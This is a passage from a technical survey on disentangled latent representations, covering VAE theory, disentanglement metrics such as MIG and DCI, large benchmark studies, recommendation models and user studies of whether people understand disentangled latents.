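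Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, worked out the connection exactly. Under his definition, a decoder disentangles the data if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Different latents have orthogonal effects on the output.
- The strength of each latent's effect does not depend on the other latents.

Gupta and colleagues' coloured shape violates the second condition because hue has a stronger effect on larger shapes. Allen shows that uncorrelated noise encourages both conditions only on average, and only around the latent values the encoder assigns to real examples. This may be why VAEs disentangle in some training runs and not in others. A higher β widens the encoder's ranges, so the conditions apply to larger, overlapping regions. Starting with a high β and lowering it during training gave good disentanglement and sharp reconstructions of dSprites.

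Allen also proves that a VAE can identify factors even if they are all Gaussian, provided that they affect the data with different strengths. This is consistent with the rotation example because the VAE identifies the independent components of the data distribution. If u and v had generated the images, the VAE would still return a and b. Allen considers this harmless because the data contain no trace of the original axes. It may be a problem for an interpretable model, since a doctor might have a name for u but not for a.

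A VAE's preferred axes can match the true factors because of a feature of the dataset. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) slightly altered each image in standard datasets, preserving all the factors but changing the pattern of variance. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method of a different type performed as well as before. Success on artificial shapes is therefore weak evidence that a VAE will find meaningful axes in medical or financial data.

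### Three ways to lose accuracy

Disentanglement need not reduce accuracy. Suppose an invertible encoder g turns each input x into latents z = g(x), so that x = g⁻¹(z). For any model h that predicts the outcome from x, the model h(g⁻¹(z)) makes the same predictions from z. The best predictor from the latents is therefore exactly as good as the best predictor from the raw data, whether or not the latents are disentangled. Normalising flows are neural networks that are invertible by design, and Simon and colleagues used them to test their theory. An encoder that is not invertible also preserves accuracy if it discards only details irrelevant to the outcome.

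In practice, a disentangled predictor can lose accuracy in three ways, which call for different remedies.

When an encoder compresses a mammogram, whether it drops a detail such as a tiny calcification depends on β, the weight on the compression penalty. Suppose half of all scans show a calcification, and recording whether it is present improves the reconstruction term by 2 nats on average. Recording this takes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.69, less than the improvement, so the model keeps the calcification. With β = 4, the penalty rises to 2.77, so the model drops it, however important it is for the diagnosis.

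**The head is too simple.** This is the approximation error of a restricted model class, and it can occur even with perfect latents. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when a and b are both above average or both below. If the factors are independent, neither one alone predicts the illness, so a linear head does no better than chance. Adding the product of a and b as a third term fixes this and keeps the model easy to read.

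The choice of axes can affect the accuracy of an additive model, which fits one curve per latent and sums them. Suppose the risk score is a², because unusually small and unusually large values are both dangerous. An additive model can represent this perfectly on the original axes. On the rotated axes, a² becomes (u² + v²)/2 + uv, and no sum of separate curves can reproduce the product uv. If the factors are independent standard Gaussians, the best additive model on the rotated axes accounts for only half the variance in the score. Disentangled latents would therefore make this interpretable model more accurate. A flexible neural network would do equally well on either set of axes, and so would a linear head if the true relationship were linear.

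Identifiability theorems do not remove this source of error, because they usually guarantee recovery of each latent only up to a nonlinear stretch. If the model learns a³ instead of a, a linear head cannot undo the change, but an additive model can by fitting a curve to that latent.

**The penalty conflicts with the data.** A β above 1 pushes the latents towards independence, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, explain, but real factors are often correlated. Suppose heart size and body size are both roughly Gaussian and have a correlation of 0.8. Latents that follow them faithfully have the total correlation of 0.51 nats calculated in the previous section, so even a model with the correct latents pays a penalty. It can avoid the penalty in two ways:

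- It can mix the factors. The sum and the difference of heart size and body size are uncorrelated, so latents that follow these have a total correlation of zero. A linear head loses no accuracy, but neither latent represents heart size any more.
- It can make the latents noisier. Adding independent noise with 60% of each factor's variance reduces the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5. The latents still have the right meaning, but each one now accounts for only 62.5% of the variation in its factor.

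The loss can be especially large if the outcome depends on the difference between the factors, such as whether a heart is large for the patient's body. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference has only one ninth the variance of the sum, so a little noise can hide it. A weaker penalty or a method that allows dependent factors would address this problem, but a more flexible head could not restore the lost information.

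A developer with enough labelled data can find where accuracy is lost by training three models: a flexible network on the raw data, a flexible network on the latents, and the interpretable head on the same latents. If their accuracies are 90%, 86% and 85%, the encoder loses about four points and the simple head about one more. Retraining the encoder with a weaker independence penalty shows how much of the four-point loss is due to the penalty. With few labels, the comparison is less reliable because the network on the raw data may overfit and do worse than the other two.

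## Controlled experiments on disentanglement and prediction

To test whether a latent tracks only the size of a mole, a developer needs to know the mole's true size and other properties in each photograph. Most experiments on disentanglement therefore use synthetic images, which a program draws from factor values that the researchers choose. dSprites, for example, contains one image for every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, for a total of 737,280 images.

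With such data, researchers have exact labels for every factor and can redraw any image with a single factor changed. The factors are also independent by design, and the images contain nothing irrelevant. These conditions are unusually favourable to the methods, so a failure on dSprites is more informative than a success.

### Two scores and where they disagree

The mutual information gap, or MIG, measures how clearly a single latent stands out as the carrier of a factor. The calculation for one factor has three steps:

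1. For each latent, estimate its mutual information with the factor, which is the number of bits its value reveals about the factor.
2. Subtract the second-highest number from the highest.
3. Divide by the factor's entropy, the number of bits needed to know the factor completely.

A factor with four equally common values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the most informative latent carries 1.6 bits about it and the next carries 0.4, the score is (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The MIG of the representation is the average score over all factors. A score can be low because the information is spread across several latents or because the encoder has lost most of it. If two latents carry 1 bit each, the gap is zero, although together they may determine the factor completely. If one latent carries 0.2 bits and the others carry none, the score is 0.1.

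The DCI disentanglement score starts from the latents instead. For each factor, researchers train a classifier, such as a set of boosted trees, to predict the factor from all the latents, and record how heavily it relies on each one. They then take one latent and work out how its importance is divided among the K factors, as shares p₁ to p_K. The latent's score is:

1 − entropy of the shares, with logarithms to base K

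A latent's DCI disentanglement score is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average weighted by each latent's importance. With two factors, even a latent whose importance is 90% for size and 10% for position scores only 0.53. If the dataset has three more factors, none of which involve this latent, the same latent scores 0.80, so DCI scores from datasets with different numbers of factors are hard to compare.

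MIG and DCI can give completely different scores to the same representation. Suppose size and position each take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The table shows three ways to store them.

| How the latents store size and position | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| One latent each | 1 | 1 |
| Both in one latent, as 4 × size + position | 1 | 0 |
| Each copied into two latents | 0 | 1 |

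The combined latent takes 16 values, each of which determines both factors, so the MIG is perfect even though the latent does not represent either factor alone. This mixing would be a serious problem for an interpretable model. The copied latents are a much smaller problem, since a reader only has to add the contributions of two latents with the same meaning.

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores use batches of images in which one factor stays fixed and the others vary, and measure how accurately a simple classifier predicts the fixed factor from the latents. The SAP score resembles MIG but compares how well the two best latents predict a factor. The Modularity score uses mutual information to test whether each latent depends on at most one factor.

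Locatello and colleagues compared all six scores in 2019. On dSprites and two of its variants, every score except Modularity correlated strongly with the others, but on the remaining datasets the correlations were mild. MIG and DCI usually ranked models similarly, probably because trained VAEs seldom produce codes as extreme as those in the table. In the extended version of the study, with over 14,000 models, they traced the remaining disagreements to different definitions of disentanglement and different ways of estimating how factors and latents are related.

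A disentanglement score can depend a lot on how it is estimated. Gupta and colleagues scored a β-VAE trained on dSprites with a measure of whether each latent is specific to one factor. Computing this measure requires sorting the latents' values into bins. The model scored 0.82 with 10 bins and 0.71 with 50.

The same experiments, from August 2026, show that a model can score well on average and still fail to capture one factor. The team trained β-VAEs on images of an object that varied only in hue and size. For five of the seven penalty weights they tried, the specificity score was above 0.9. But hue is circular, and a single latent varies along a line, so it cannot represent hue without a break. The model had split hue between two latents, which carried 67% and 58% of the information about it. Traversing the better one took every image from green-cyan to red-magenta, but some images passed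 through yellow and others through blue. Anyone who labelled this latent "hue" would misread it for about half of the images. With the team's own method, which has a circular structure built in, one coordinate carried 89% of the information.

None of these scores can be computed for ordinary data, because they all require the true factor values for many examples. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores also require a program that can generate new examples with one factor fixed. A hospital with unlabelled heartbeat recordings has neither, and may not know what the factors are. If it had the factor values, it could use them to train the encoder.

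### More than 12,000 models

By 2018, several teams had reported that their new penalty disentangled better than earlier ones. Locatello and colleagues tested these claims under equal conditions. They implemented six methods: the β-VAE, its version with rising capacity, FactorVAE, the β-TCVAE and two forms of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlations between latents directly. Each method used the same network architecture with ten latents. The team tried six penalty strengths per method and trained every combination with 50 random seeds on seven datasets, which makes 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models. (The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights.)

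The datasets were dSprites, three harder versions of it, and three sets of object images: Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. One of the harder versions places the shapes on random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The computing would have taken about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed, which therefore mattered about as much as the method. Differences in seed often led a model with a poor setting to score higher than one with a good setting. The team fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values, but the seed would still have affected the scores.

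This would matter less if developers could train 50 models and keep the best. They can compute a disentanglement score for each model on synthetic images, but on real data they need a way to choose without labels. The team tried several quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the estimated total correlation, but none was consistently related to the disentanglement scores.

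They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on a labeled dataset and reusing them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the settings that scored best for one seed, trained with a different seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well.

| Where the team reused the settings | At least as good as a random model |
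|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

Ties count as successes here, so chance would give slightly more than 50%. One of the last two rows would apply to a hospital that copied the best settings from dSprites, and it would do little better than if it had picked a model at random. Good settings did transfer between dSprites and its coloured version, but those two datasets are nearly the same.

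The penalties in these methods act on latents that include the encoder's random noise, but a prediction head normally receives only the means. As the penalty grew stronger, the noisy latents became less correlated, as intended, but the means generally became more correlated. The exception was the first form of DIP-VAE, which penalises correlation between the means themselves. With the other methods, noise can hide correlation between the means. Suppose, for example, that the means of two latents have a correlation of 0.9 but a variance of only 0.1, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The noisy latents then have a correlation of only 0.09, so the penalty is close to zero despite the strong correlation between the means.

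The study also tested the old argument that disentangled latents should make new tasks easier to learn. The team trained logistic regression and boosted trees to predict the true factors from the latents. They then divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000, a ratio that Chi and colleagues later used for flow matching. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

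Disentanglement correlated with accuracy on the dSprites datasets and, to some extent, on Shapes3D, but not on the other datasets. The reason for the correlation is unclear, because some disentanglement scores also rise when a representation contains more information about the factors. Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better-disentangled models might show a benefit that theirs did not. They also did not test interpretability.

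The impossibility theorem left open the possibility that real methods would work when their assumptions suited the data. These results suggest that they sometimes do, but that a developer who wants an interpretable predictor and has no labels cannot tell when. Methods that use pairs of images or a few labels avoid some of this problem, but the study did not cover them.

### Solving visual puzzles

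Predicting a single factor is very easy, so van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) chose a harder task in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* They generated puzzles like Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are common in IQ tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing picture from six options. In every row, one to three factors stay constant. For example, the pictures in a row might share a background colour while their shapes and positions vary. To make each wrong option, the team took the right answer, changed one of the factors that had to stay constant, and drew new random values for the factors that were free to vary.

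The team trained 360 encoders with methods similar to those in Locatello and colleagues' study, half on a modified version of dSprites and half on Shapes3D. It then trained ten reasoning networks on the latents of each encoder, 3,600 in all. Each reasoning network compares the pictures two at a time and scores each possible answer. A person cannot follow this computation, so the experiment tests how easily a network learns from the latents, not interpretability.

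For the first 20,000 training steps, encoders with higher disentanglement scores on FactorVAE or BetaVAE led to more accurate reasoning networks on both datasets. The link was slightly weaker for DCI and much weaker for MIG. This pattern makes sense because the task consists of comparisons. If background colour has its own latent, the network can check whether two pictures share a background by comparing one pair of numbers. MIG penalises encoders that split a factor across two latents, but comparing two pairs of numbers is hardly more difficult.

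After 100,000 steps, the advantage had mostly disappeared. Accuracy then depended more on the reconstruction error, which indicates whether the latents contain the necessary information. Given enough examples, the network apparently learned to separate the factors itself.

Even early in training, the network had already seen many puzzles. It saw 32 new ones at each step, so 20,000 steps correspond to 640,000 puzzles, and the first measurement came after 32,000. Few medical datasets have that many labelled cases. The experiment did not test whether disentanglement helps even more with only a few hundred patients, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable gain with 100 examples on their simpler task.

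*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the puzzle experiment on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of images that share some factors. The benefit again appeared only with relatively little training, where encoders with a lower reconstruction loss on the pairs led to clearly better reasoning. Developers can compute this loss without knowing any factor values, so training on pairs may avoid the selection problem.

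Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, questioned whether disentanglement had caused the gain. They suspected informativeness instead, meaning how accurately a linear model can recover the factors from all the latents together. For example, neither of the rotated latents u and v from the previous section follows a single factor, but each factor is exactly a weighted sum of the two, so they are fully informative even though they are completely entangled. A reasoning network begins by computing weighted sums, so it should have little trouble using u and v.

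The team trained 360 VAEs of the same kinds as before and 360 encoders with BYOL, which trains an encoder to represent two altered copies of an image similarly and has no penalty that encourages separate factors. For each encoder, the team trained five reasoning networks of the earlier type and five transformers, 7,200 in total. The best BYOL encoders did slightly better on the puzzles than the best VAEs. Informativeness also predicted accuracy better than disentanglement did, and among encoders with closely matched informativeness, disentanglement added little. Nai and colleagues conclude that disentangled encoders did well in earlier studies because they also tended to be more informative. They argue that van Steenkiste and colleagues missed this partly by underestimating how well a linear model could recover the factors.

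This is a strong objection to the claim that disentanglement improves accuracy, but a much weaker one to using disentangled latents for interpretability, where the aim is for a person to be able to read them. The small difference between the best VAEs and the best BYOL encoders suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small, at least for puzzles made from simple shapes. This evidence is indirect, because the best VAE for the puzzles need not be the most disentangled one.

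### Correlated factors and unfamiliar images

All of these experiments used independent factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained 4,260 models on images in which some factors varied together. Existing methods failed to separate the correlated factors. The paper also proves that, in this setting, any model that fits the data as well as the true one is entangled, so better training cannot solve the problem. Very few labels were enough to realign the latents after training.

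The failure could be serious for a lender. Suppose income correlates with age in the training data, and the lender removes the age latent to keep the model from using age. If the income latent partly encodes age, the model still uses age, and its explanation does not show this.

Methods that do not penalise dependence between latents may cope better with correlated factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains an encoder so that parts of different images recombine into plausible new ones. On Shapes3D with independent factors, its average DCI score was 0.837. With one, two and three correlated pairs, it was 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801. These drops are too small to distinguish from chance, because each condition had only three seeds and the scores with independent factors had a spread of 0.105. The test is encouraging, but it covers only one artificial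 dataset and one level of correlation.

A model may also be given images unlike those it was trained on. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) created a dataset of one million simulated images of a robot set-up and more than 1,800 labelled photographs of the real one. They found that disentanglement was a good predictor of how well a prediction head performed outside its training conditions. A plausible reason is that if colour has its own latent, a head trained to locate red cubes can ignore colour and still locate blue ones. Nai and colleagues are more sceptical about the role of disentanglement in transfer, and cite a later study with real robots, also by Träuble and co-workers, whose findings closely match their own.

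Models have trouble with new combinations or ranges of familiar factors. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches, some with full labels. They held back part of the factor space, for example by training on small and medium-sized objects and testing on large ones. All the approaches struggled to infer the factor that had moved outside its training range, and they did worse on more realistic images. The models could still infer the other factors fairly well, though. In a medical setting, a model might infer the wrong size for an unusually large mole but roughly the right skin brightness.

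### Five recommendation models

Recommendation systems let researchers test disentanglement on real human behaviour. These systems turn a user's history into latents and predict what the user will choose next. In *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) reproduced five models on four datasets: CDs from Amazon, films from MovieLens, businesses on Yelp and children's books on Goodreads. The datasets each contain between 570,000 and 5.1 million interactions.

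Nobody knows the true factors behind a person's taste, so the team built substitutes. For CDs, films and businesses, it grouped the 100 most popular tags or categories into 20 clusters and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of their items belonged to it. For books, it used the names of readers' bookshelves.

The table covers four of the five models. PureSVD is a simple linear method. MultiVAE is a VAE without a special penalty to encourage disentanglement, and the β-VAE adds the heavier penalty to a similar design. MacridVAE first separates a user's broad interests, such as product categories, and then applies a heavy penalty within each. Each cell gives the recall in the top ten recommendations (roughly the share of a user's held-back items that appear there), followed by the DCI disentanglement score.

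| Dataset | PureSVD | MultiVAE | β-VAE | MacridVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CDs | 0.039 / 0.264 | 0.109 / 0.214 | 0.076 / 0.130 | 0.182 / 0.202 |
| MovieLens | 0.367 / 0.157 | 0.366 / 0.186 | 0.338 / 0.131 | 0.381 / 0.121 |
| Yelp | 0.039 / 0.299 | 0.073 / 0.219 | 0.060 / 0.188 | 0.083 / 0.221 |
| Goodreads | 0.250 / 0.122 | 0.377 / 0.138 | 0.334 / 0.105 | 0.408 / 0.159 |

MacridVAE gave the best recommendations on every dataset, but it was the most disentangled model only on Goodreads, and on MovieLens it was the least disentangled. PureSVD was the most disentangled on Amazon and Yelp, where its recommendations were the worst of the four models. Dervishaj and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between disentanglement and recommendation quality when they accounted for differences between models, but none when they accounted for differences between datasets. They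 conclude that their results do not support the supposed trade-off between disentanglement and accuracy.

The β-VAE column complicates this conclusion. On all four datasets, the β-VAE gave worse recommendations than MultiVAE and was less disentangled. A penalty meant to encourage disentanglement can apparently reduce accuracy without increasing disentanglement, though the two models were also tuned differently, so the penalty may not be the only cause. Since no score in the table reaches 0.3, the study cannot show how a well-disentangled recommendation model would perform.

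The scores were hard to reproduce. An earlier paper had reported a disentanglement score of 0.745 for the β-VAE on MovieLens, but Dervishaj and colleagues got less than 0.2. They tried other classifiers and asked for the original code, but its developers did not make it available. Part of the difference may come from how each team constructed the substitute factors, a problem that affects any disentanglement score on real data.

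The clearest positive result was a correlation of 0.51 to 0.95 between disentanglement and an automatic measure of interpretability. To compute this measure, the team used a post-hoc method, LIME or SHAP, to estimate how much each latent contributes to each of the classifiers that predict the factors from the latents. The measure is high when different classifiers rely on different latents. For example, the jazz and rock classifiers get the maximum value as a pair if jazz uses only the third latent and rock only the seventh, and zero if both rely equally on the same latents.

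This is very close to the definition of disentanglement, and the DCI score uses the same classifiers. For the three ways of storing size and position in the earlier table, the interpretability measure would be 1, 0 and 1, the same as DCI. The correlation is therefore good evidence that two ways of estimating a latent's importance roughly agree, but weak evidence that disentanglement makes a model easier to understand. No people took part in the measurement, so a latent that only the jazz classifier used would count as perfectly interpretable even if nobody could tell by looking at it that it had anything to do with jazz. Dervishaj and colleagues also point out that interpretable latents do not necessarily make the whole model or its recommendations interpretable.

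## Experiments on whether people understand disentangled models

A disentanglement score compares latents with the factors that generated the data, and it can be computed without anyone looking at the latents. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) instead compare latents with the concepts of a particular reader. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow a diagnosis, but most patients have never heard the word, so latents that a doctor can interpret may mean nothing to a patient.

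### Alignment with a person's concepts

Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept they use to describe an object, such as size or colour. Turning a knob changes the object, and the person watches what happens to the latents. If they can work out which latent belongs to which knob and how it responds, they can give the latent the name of the concept. This works if the latents are aligned with the person's concepts, which takes two conditions:

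- Each latent depends on only one concept.
- Turning the knob up always moves the latent in the same direction, at least on average.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, as Marconato and colleagues prove. The second is an additional requirement. In this invented example, three different latents depend on the diameter of a mole and on nothing else:

| Diameter | 2 mm | 4 mm | 6 mm | 8 mm |
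|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned latent | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shuffled latent | 1 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Folded latent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All three are perfectly disentangled. But suppose the prediction head gives the latent a positive weight, and a dermatologist reads this as "larger moles are riskier". That is correct only for the aligned latent. With the shuffled latent, the model considers 6 mm moles the most dangerous and 4 mm moles the safest. With the folded latent, it cannot distinguish the smallest moles from the largest. (A continuous encoder that gives every diameter its own value cannot shuffle them, but nothing in the definition of disentanglement rules out folding.)

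Alignment also depends on which concepts the person has. Most people don't understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, and judge ripeness by its redness instead. Whitney's blended stock-market latent has the same problem, because it matches no single concept that an analyst uses.

Some concepts, such as an object's position, need several latents. Marconato and colleagues allow these latents to be mixed with each other if the person can still anticipate how the numbers will change. Rotated coordinates would probably pass, but a complicated distortion of the plane might not, even if it preserves all the information. How simple the mixing must be depends on the person's knowledge and mental capacity, so there is no general formula for it. Methods that represent each factor with a token of many numbers, such as flow matching, would have to meet this looser standard.

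Single latents can be checked with a version of the DCI score that uses linear regression to predict the concepts from the latents. A perfect score implies both conditions, but the check can penalise a latent that rises with its concept nonlinearly. It also needs examples labelled with the person's concepts. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) proposes an index of how well latents are separated that does not require the true factors. A hospital could compute such an index on its own data, but it would measure only separation, the first condition.

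Even perfect alignment doesn't guarantee understanding, because a reader may be distracted or have too much information to take in. Perfect alignment isn't necessary either, since people can communicate despite small differences in what they mean by a word, and a concept that never appears in an explanation doesn't need to be aligned. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a particular group of people understands a particular model.

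### What user studies measure

Studies use "understanding" for several different things. For a dermatologist working with the mole model, these could be:

- Perceived understanding: she feels that the size latent makes sense.
- Prediction of the model's behaviour: she can tell in advance how the risk score would change if the mole were larger.
- Error detection: she notices that the latent also reacts to the distance of the camera.
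- Better decisions: her diagnoses are more accurate with the latents than with the risk score alone.

Success on one test of understanding does not guarantee success on another. A clinician might feel confident about a latent she has misread, or predict the model's score correctly without realising that the model is wrong. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a user study of post-hoc explanations, separates trust in the model, understanding of the model, understanding of the explanation, and influence on the clinician. That influence can be harmful, since an explanation can also lead a clinician to a wrong diagnosis.

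### Rebuilding a target with sliders

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct experiment on disentangled latents. Participants saw two images from the same decoder, a starting image and a target, and tried to reproduce the target as efficiently as possible. They moved sliders, one for each latent of the starting image, and the image changed immediately. The screen displayed the percentage of agreement between the two images, and a task was complete at 90%. Participants could skip a task after trying for 30 seconds.

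Ross and colleagues expected people who understood the sliders to know which one to move and in which direction. They used two synthetic datasets with five factors each. One was dSprites. The other consisted of curves that add a straight line to a wave:

height at time t = slope × t + intercept + amplitude × sin(frequency × t + phase)

For each dataset, participants worked with three models in random order. In one, the sliders controlled the true factors. The other two were a VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, each with five latents. Fifteen people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, did five tasks per model on the shapes, and another fifteen did the same on the curves. They rated the difficulty from 1 to 7.

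| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Tasks completed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Shapes | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |

The difference in completion rates between the true factors and the autoencoder is large, and it is statistically significant on both datasets even after Ross and colleagues corrected for the study's 435 tests. The VAE's completion rates lie in between, but their differences from those of the other two models are only marginally significant.

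The VAEs had the same DCI score on both datasets, but participants found the shapes VAE almost as hard to use as the autoencoder and the curves VAE almost as easy as the true factors. A small pilot, in which three graduate students talked through what they were doing, suggests why. On the curves, a student quickly found one slider for the slope and another for the height. On the shapes, two of the VAE's sliders moved the object diagonally, which is the problem of rotated axes from the theory section, and this confused the student who used them. With the true factors, the same student had identified all five sliders during the first task.

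### Why a simpler test failed

In a more conventional test by Ross and colleagues, another 60 people saw an image and judged whether one hidden latent was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either examples of each level or traversals. Each combination of dataset and display again had fifteen people, and the synthetic study had 90 participants in total.

In this single-dimension task, participants who had examples on the screen were right 75% of the time for the true factors of the shapes and 61% for the autoencoder. For the curves, they were right 65% of the time for the true factors and 81% for the autoencoder. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

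In interviews, participants described matching pictures by eye without trying to work out what the latent meant. The autoencoder sometimes made this easy because its examples of "high" and "low" varied little. Some true factors were hard for reasons unrelated to disentanglement. For example, a shape turned almost 360 degrees looks like one that has barely turned, so "high" and "low" rotation are nearly indistinguishable.

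The format of the traversals also mattered. Participants judged a shape's vertical position almost perfectly but struggled with its horizontal position, probably because the row of images ran in the same direction as the movement. Developers usually name latents by looking at such rows, so they may misjudge a latent that would be obvious with a slider. But sliders don't remove the ambiguity in a single image, and a doctor checking whether the encoder has given a patient the right value faces something like the single-dimension task.

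### Handwritten digits

The second online study used handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. It assigned 15 of its 105 participants to each of seven models. Each participant had seven targets, needed 75% agreement and could skip a target after 45 seconds. The semi-supervised model was a β-TCVAE also trained on digit labels, so users could choose the digit with a button and adjust its style with the sliders. The last column gives the error in reconstructing digits not seen in training.

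| Model | Sliders | Tasks completed | Difficulty | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 38% | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 5 | 40% | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 5 | 51% | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 5 | 73% | 3.4 | 20.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 10 | 71% | 4.4 | 20.7 |

The ordinary VAE was no easier to use than the autoencoder. The β-TCVAE did better, which is the study's best evidence that a disentanglement penalty without labels helps people, but this evidence isn't strong. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the difference between the β-TCVAE and the autoencoder, while the study's corrected threshold was 0.00011. The model with labels showed the most convincing improvement, and its images also stayed much closer to the target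 throughout the attempts.

Ross and colleagues kept only people who had completed at least one of the seven tasks, which complicates the comparison between models. With ten sliders, 88% of participants passed this filter for the semi-supervised model but only 42% for the autoencoder. If everyone excluded had completed no tasks, the completion rates without the filter would be about 62% and 15%, a gap of 48 points instead of 36. So the filter probably makes the autoencoder look better than it was. It also removed some people who never noticed the digit buttons, which makes the semi-supervised model and InfoGAN look better.

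Ten students who thought aloud while they worked gave similar opinions. None found the autoencoder comprehensible. All who labelled the semi-supervised model's digit button recognised that it chose the digit, and several independently identified the same slider as controlling rotation. Their labels for the β-TCVAE were less consistent. For one slider, they wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", which suggests that it changed both the style and the digit.

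Perceived understanding and performance did not always change together. When the semi-supervised model went from five sliders to ten, the students' average agreement that they understood many of the latents fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5, but the online workers' completion rate barely changed. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the students and online workers were different people and only five students used each version.

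A person can also complete the tasks without understanding the sliders, by moving one at a time and watching the agreement percentage. Several students did this with the autoencoder, and one said it took so little thought that they could have held a conversation while doing it. Ross and colleagues argue that understanding still explains most of the differences, because people who could name the sliders worked more directly, and because performance with the interpretable models improved most consistently over the session.

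They also considered whether some models were easier to use only because those models could produce fewer images, which leaves less to search through. The semi-supervised model is a counterexample, since it was easier to use than the β-TCVAE and also reconstructed digits more accurately. Still, the experiment doesn't measure how much detail a model keeps. Each model's own decoder generates the targets, so a decoder that never draws calcifications could still do well on mammograms. More usable latents may also mean less accurate reconstruction, as the table shows that the semi-supervised model's reconstruction error with ten sliders was nearly three times the autoencoder's. However, reconstruction error doesn't measure how accurately a model predicts an outcome, and the experiment didn't test prediction.

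The data were also very simple, and the participants were online workers and computer science students. Ross and colleagues warn that hundreds of sliders might overwhelm people. The results support the claim that separate latents are easier to control, but a doctor needs to understand how the latents lead from a scan to a diagnosis.

### Finding what a classifier relies on

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to error detection. They generated images of two kinds of abstract animal that differ mainly in the position of their legs. They also made colour and block shape correlate with the kind of animal, and a classifier learned to use both. Participants had to decide which of five attributes were relevant to the classifier.

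One group saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score. Another saw counterfactuals, which show how an image changes as its latents move in the direction that the linear head uses to raise or lower the score. This resembles a traversal but changes many latents together, so the study did not test disentangled latents. Sixt and colleagues removed people with copied answers or serious misunderstandings, which left 192 of the 240 who completed the study. The table shows the share of correct answers.

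| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted images | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 86% | 100% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59% | 82% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93% | 90% |
| Background | No | 96% | 79% |
| Posture | No | 70% | 71% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% |

The overall difference was not significant. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but misled some about the background, which changed very slightly in the generated images. Twelve of the 21 participants who mentioned this change concluded that the background was relevant. Traversals could mislead people in the same way, because a latent that is almost perfectly disentangled may still cause a small but visible change in something else.

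A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had discovered automatically, shown as highlighted regions in example images. Only 32% of their answers were correct, when guessing would have given 50%. Participants often could not tell whether an animal was highlighted for its colour, shape or posture.

In pilot studies, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Finding an error therefore doesn't always lead to a better decision, and a study that measures only error detection would not show this.

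### Studies with doctors and other experts

Developers often expect an expert to work out what a latent means. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), for example, looks for latents that correlate strongly with a diagnosis and has a person inspect their traversals for suspicious patterns. On one set of lung images, a latent changed both the position and the appearance of the lungs. A person can notice that both change, but the traversal alone does not show whether the classifier uses position or appearance.

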